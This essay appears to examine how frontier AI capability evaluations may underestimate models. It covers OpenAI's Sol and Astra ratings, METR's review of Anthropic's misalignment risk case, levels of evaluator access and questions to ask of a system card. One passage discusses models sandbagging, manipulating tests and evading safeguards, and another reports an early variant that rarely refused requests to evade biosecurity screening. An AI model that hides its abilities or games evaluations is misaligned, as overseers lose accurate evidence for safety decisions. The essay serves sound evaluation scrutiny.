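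Sol's rating needs particular care because OpenAI placed Sol and its sibling, Astra, on opposite sides of the threshold. Sol may be less capable, but the two models might also need different prompts or scaffolds. If testers developed a scaffold on Astra and reused it for Sol, part of the measured difference could come from the scaffold. A fair comparison would give each model the same amount of tuning on development tasks.

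OpenAI's earlier decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how a rating can rise as testing continues. OpenAI first said that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. At that level, a model can discover new security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without a human directing every stage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it believed the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

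The announcement doesn't show how much of the change came from better elicitation and how much from new tests. Either way, a company that had treated its first uncertain result as proof of safety would have been wrong. OpenAI's definition also specifies "the right tools and access", so a test without those tools could not have shown whether the model met it.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

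Elicitation quality also matters for judging whether a model might cause harm on its own. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

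Anthropic's policy allows for this kind of argument. The company says that when a risk first becomes plausible, the case that AI systems won't carry out serious sabotage may be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need more, such as monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

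If tests have underestimated what the models can do, the main support for the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being able to carry out serious sabotage and a 10% chance of trying if it could, and that the safeguards would then have a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.25%. If better elicitation showed that the first number should be 50%, the risk would be 2.5%, ten times as high.

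The true increase could be larger, because a more capable model would probably also be better at avoiding the safeguards. If the safeguards' chance of failure rose from 50% to 80%, the risk would be 4%.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also assumes that the model isn't hiding what it can do. A model with harmful aims might have a reason to sandbag, so low scores could be least reliable for the models that most need testing. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For systems able to automate AI research, it recommends considering whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key evidence.

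None of this shows that METR's conclusion was wrong, since a model far below the level needed for sabotage could be safe even if tests underestimated it by a wide margin. The reader therefore needs to know how far below that level the models were, whether testers tried fine-tuning to remove any sandbagging, and how soon a more capable version is likely to arrive. An argument that was sound for the models Anthropic had in July could fail for their successors even if the original tests had no mistakes.

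### What outside access can settle

Outside evaluators can check some of a company's work, but how much depends on what the company lets them see and do. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. With *black-box* access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With *white-box* access, they can examine the model fully and fine-tune it.

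| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

More access mainly reduces false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability the model has. The public product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials. Black-box access can remove some of these obstacles if the company supplies a version that doesn't refuse. The word probabilities that come with grey-box access can also make scores less noisy.

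Information about the company's tests also helps evaluators, even when they can't examine the model's internals. If they know that the company tested a fine-tuned version, they can interpret its scores more accurately, and if they know which scaffolds the company tried, they can spend their limited time on others. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping old versions available to outsiders after newer ones replace them, which would let outsiders run the four-score comparison of old and new prompts.

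AL1 may be too weak for some minor updates. A small change to a model's training can stop an old prompt from working, as happened with GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Evaluators with little time and information could then mistake the broken prompt for a lack of ability. AL3 is the better match when a company's decision to release a model depends on its low score.

Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or information about a model's weaknesses, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, secure reading rooms and temporary accounts.

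On 16 November 2026, OpenAI went further than testing individual models, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as assessors inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, and rules for disputes and publication. The assessors' announced subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work could reveal a good deal about how OpenAI operates without showing whether its capability scores are too low.

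Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that outsiders' access produces useful results. For elicitation, the answer depends on how evaluators use that access. A team with white-box access that reuses an old prompt may be less likely to detect a dangerous ability than a team with only black-box access that spends three weeks adapting its scaffold. In that case, if neither team finds anything, the second team's result is more reassuring.

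A published outside review may also involve no new tests. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions and have 30 days to comment on its reasoning, evidence and omissions. They can notice that a company tried only one scaffold, but they can't find out how the model would have scored with a better one unless somebody runs the test.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that giving testers access can quickly lead to improved refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including a "railfree" one without biological safeguards. An early variant that relied on the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every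 request in that test.

SecureBio found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. Refusals are unlikely to explain that result because the tests included the railfree variant. But a mixed pattern could also arise if the same prompts suit the new version on some tasks but not others, so readers of the full technical report should check whether SecureBio adapted its methods to this version.

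### Questions to ask of a system card

Readers can use the following questions to separate the claims in the GPT-6.2 system card that better elicitation could overturn from those it couldn't. If the card doesn't answer a question, the reader has only a lower bound on the model's ability, though the testing may still have been sound.

1. Which ratings place a model below a threshold? For GPT-6.2, these are the claims that both models are below Critical in biology and chemistry, that Astra is below Critical in self-improvement, and that Sol is below High.

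2. Which tests support those ratings? OpenAI lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. For self-improvement, the contents list names only evaluations for High, so a reader should look for the reasoning that places Astra below Critical. Some of the biology tests carry less weight. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe as an "internal, exploratory" test based on 21 unpublished experimental results. If a model were right half the time on 21 yes-or-no predictions, its score would have a standard error of about 11 points.

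3. Did the testers use a version that doesn't refuse? SecureBio did. The reader should check that the version behind each of OpenAI's own scores was equally unrestricted, since a company can give outsiders one variant and use another internally.

4. Did anyone adapt the prompts and scaffold to this version, or fine-tune it? For Sol's rating, the useful details are whether it got its own scaffold and whether testers tried more than one. A statement that the methods were the same as for the last model makes the two scores easier to compare, but gives less reason to believe that either is close to the ceiling.

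5. How many attempts and tokens did the model get, and was its score still rising at the end? If a score comes from one attempt per task, the reader should ask what several would have reached. This matters for AI research in particular, because a company's staff can usually try again and pick the best result.

6. How far below the threshold is the score, and what margin did the company add? The reader needs the threshold in the same units as the test. Turner also quotes a description of a simulated laboratory test in which Astra modified the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms. Even a precise score on such a task needs an argument that connects it to work with dangerous organisms in a real laboratory.

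7. Who checked the result, and how long did they have? SecureBio received access to Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. That is 15 weekdays in all, compared with the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It received the updated launch candidates only on 6 November, a week before its final report was due and 11 days before OpenAI released the model.
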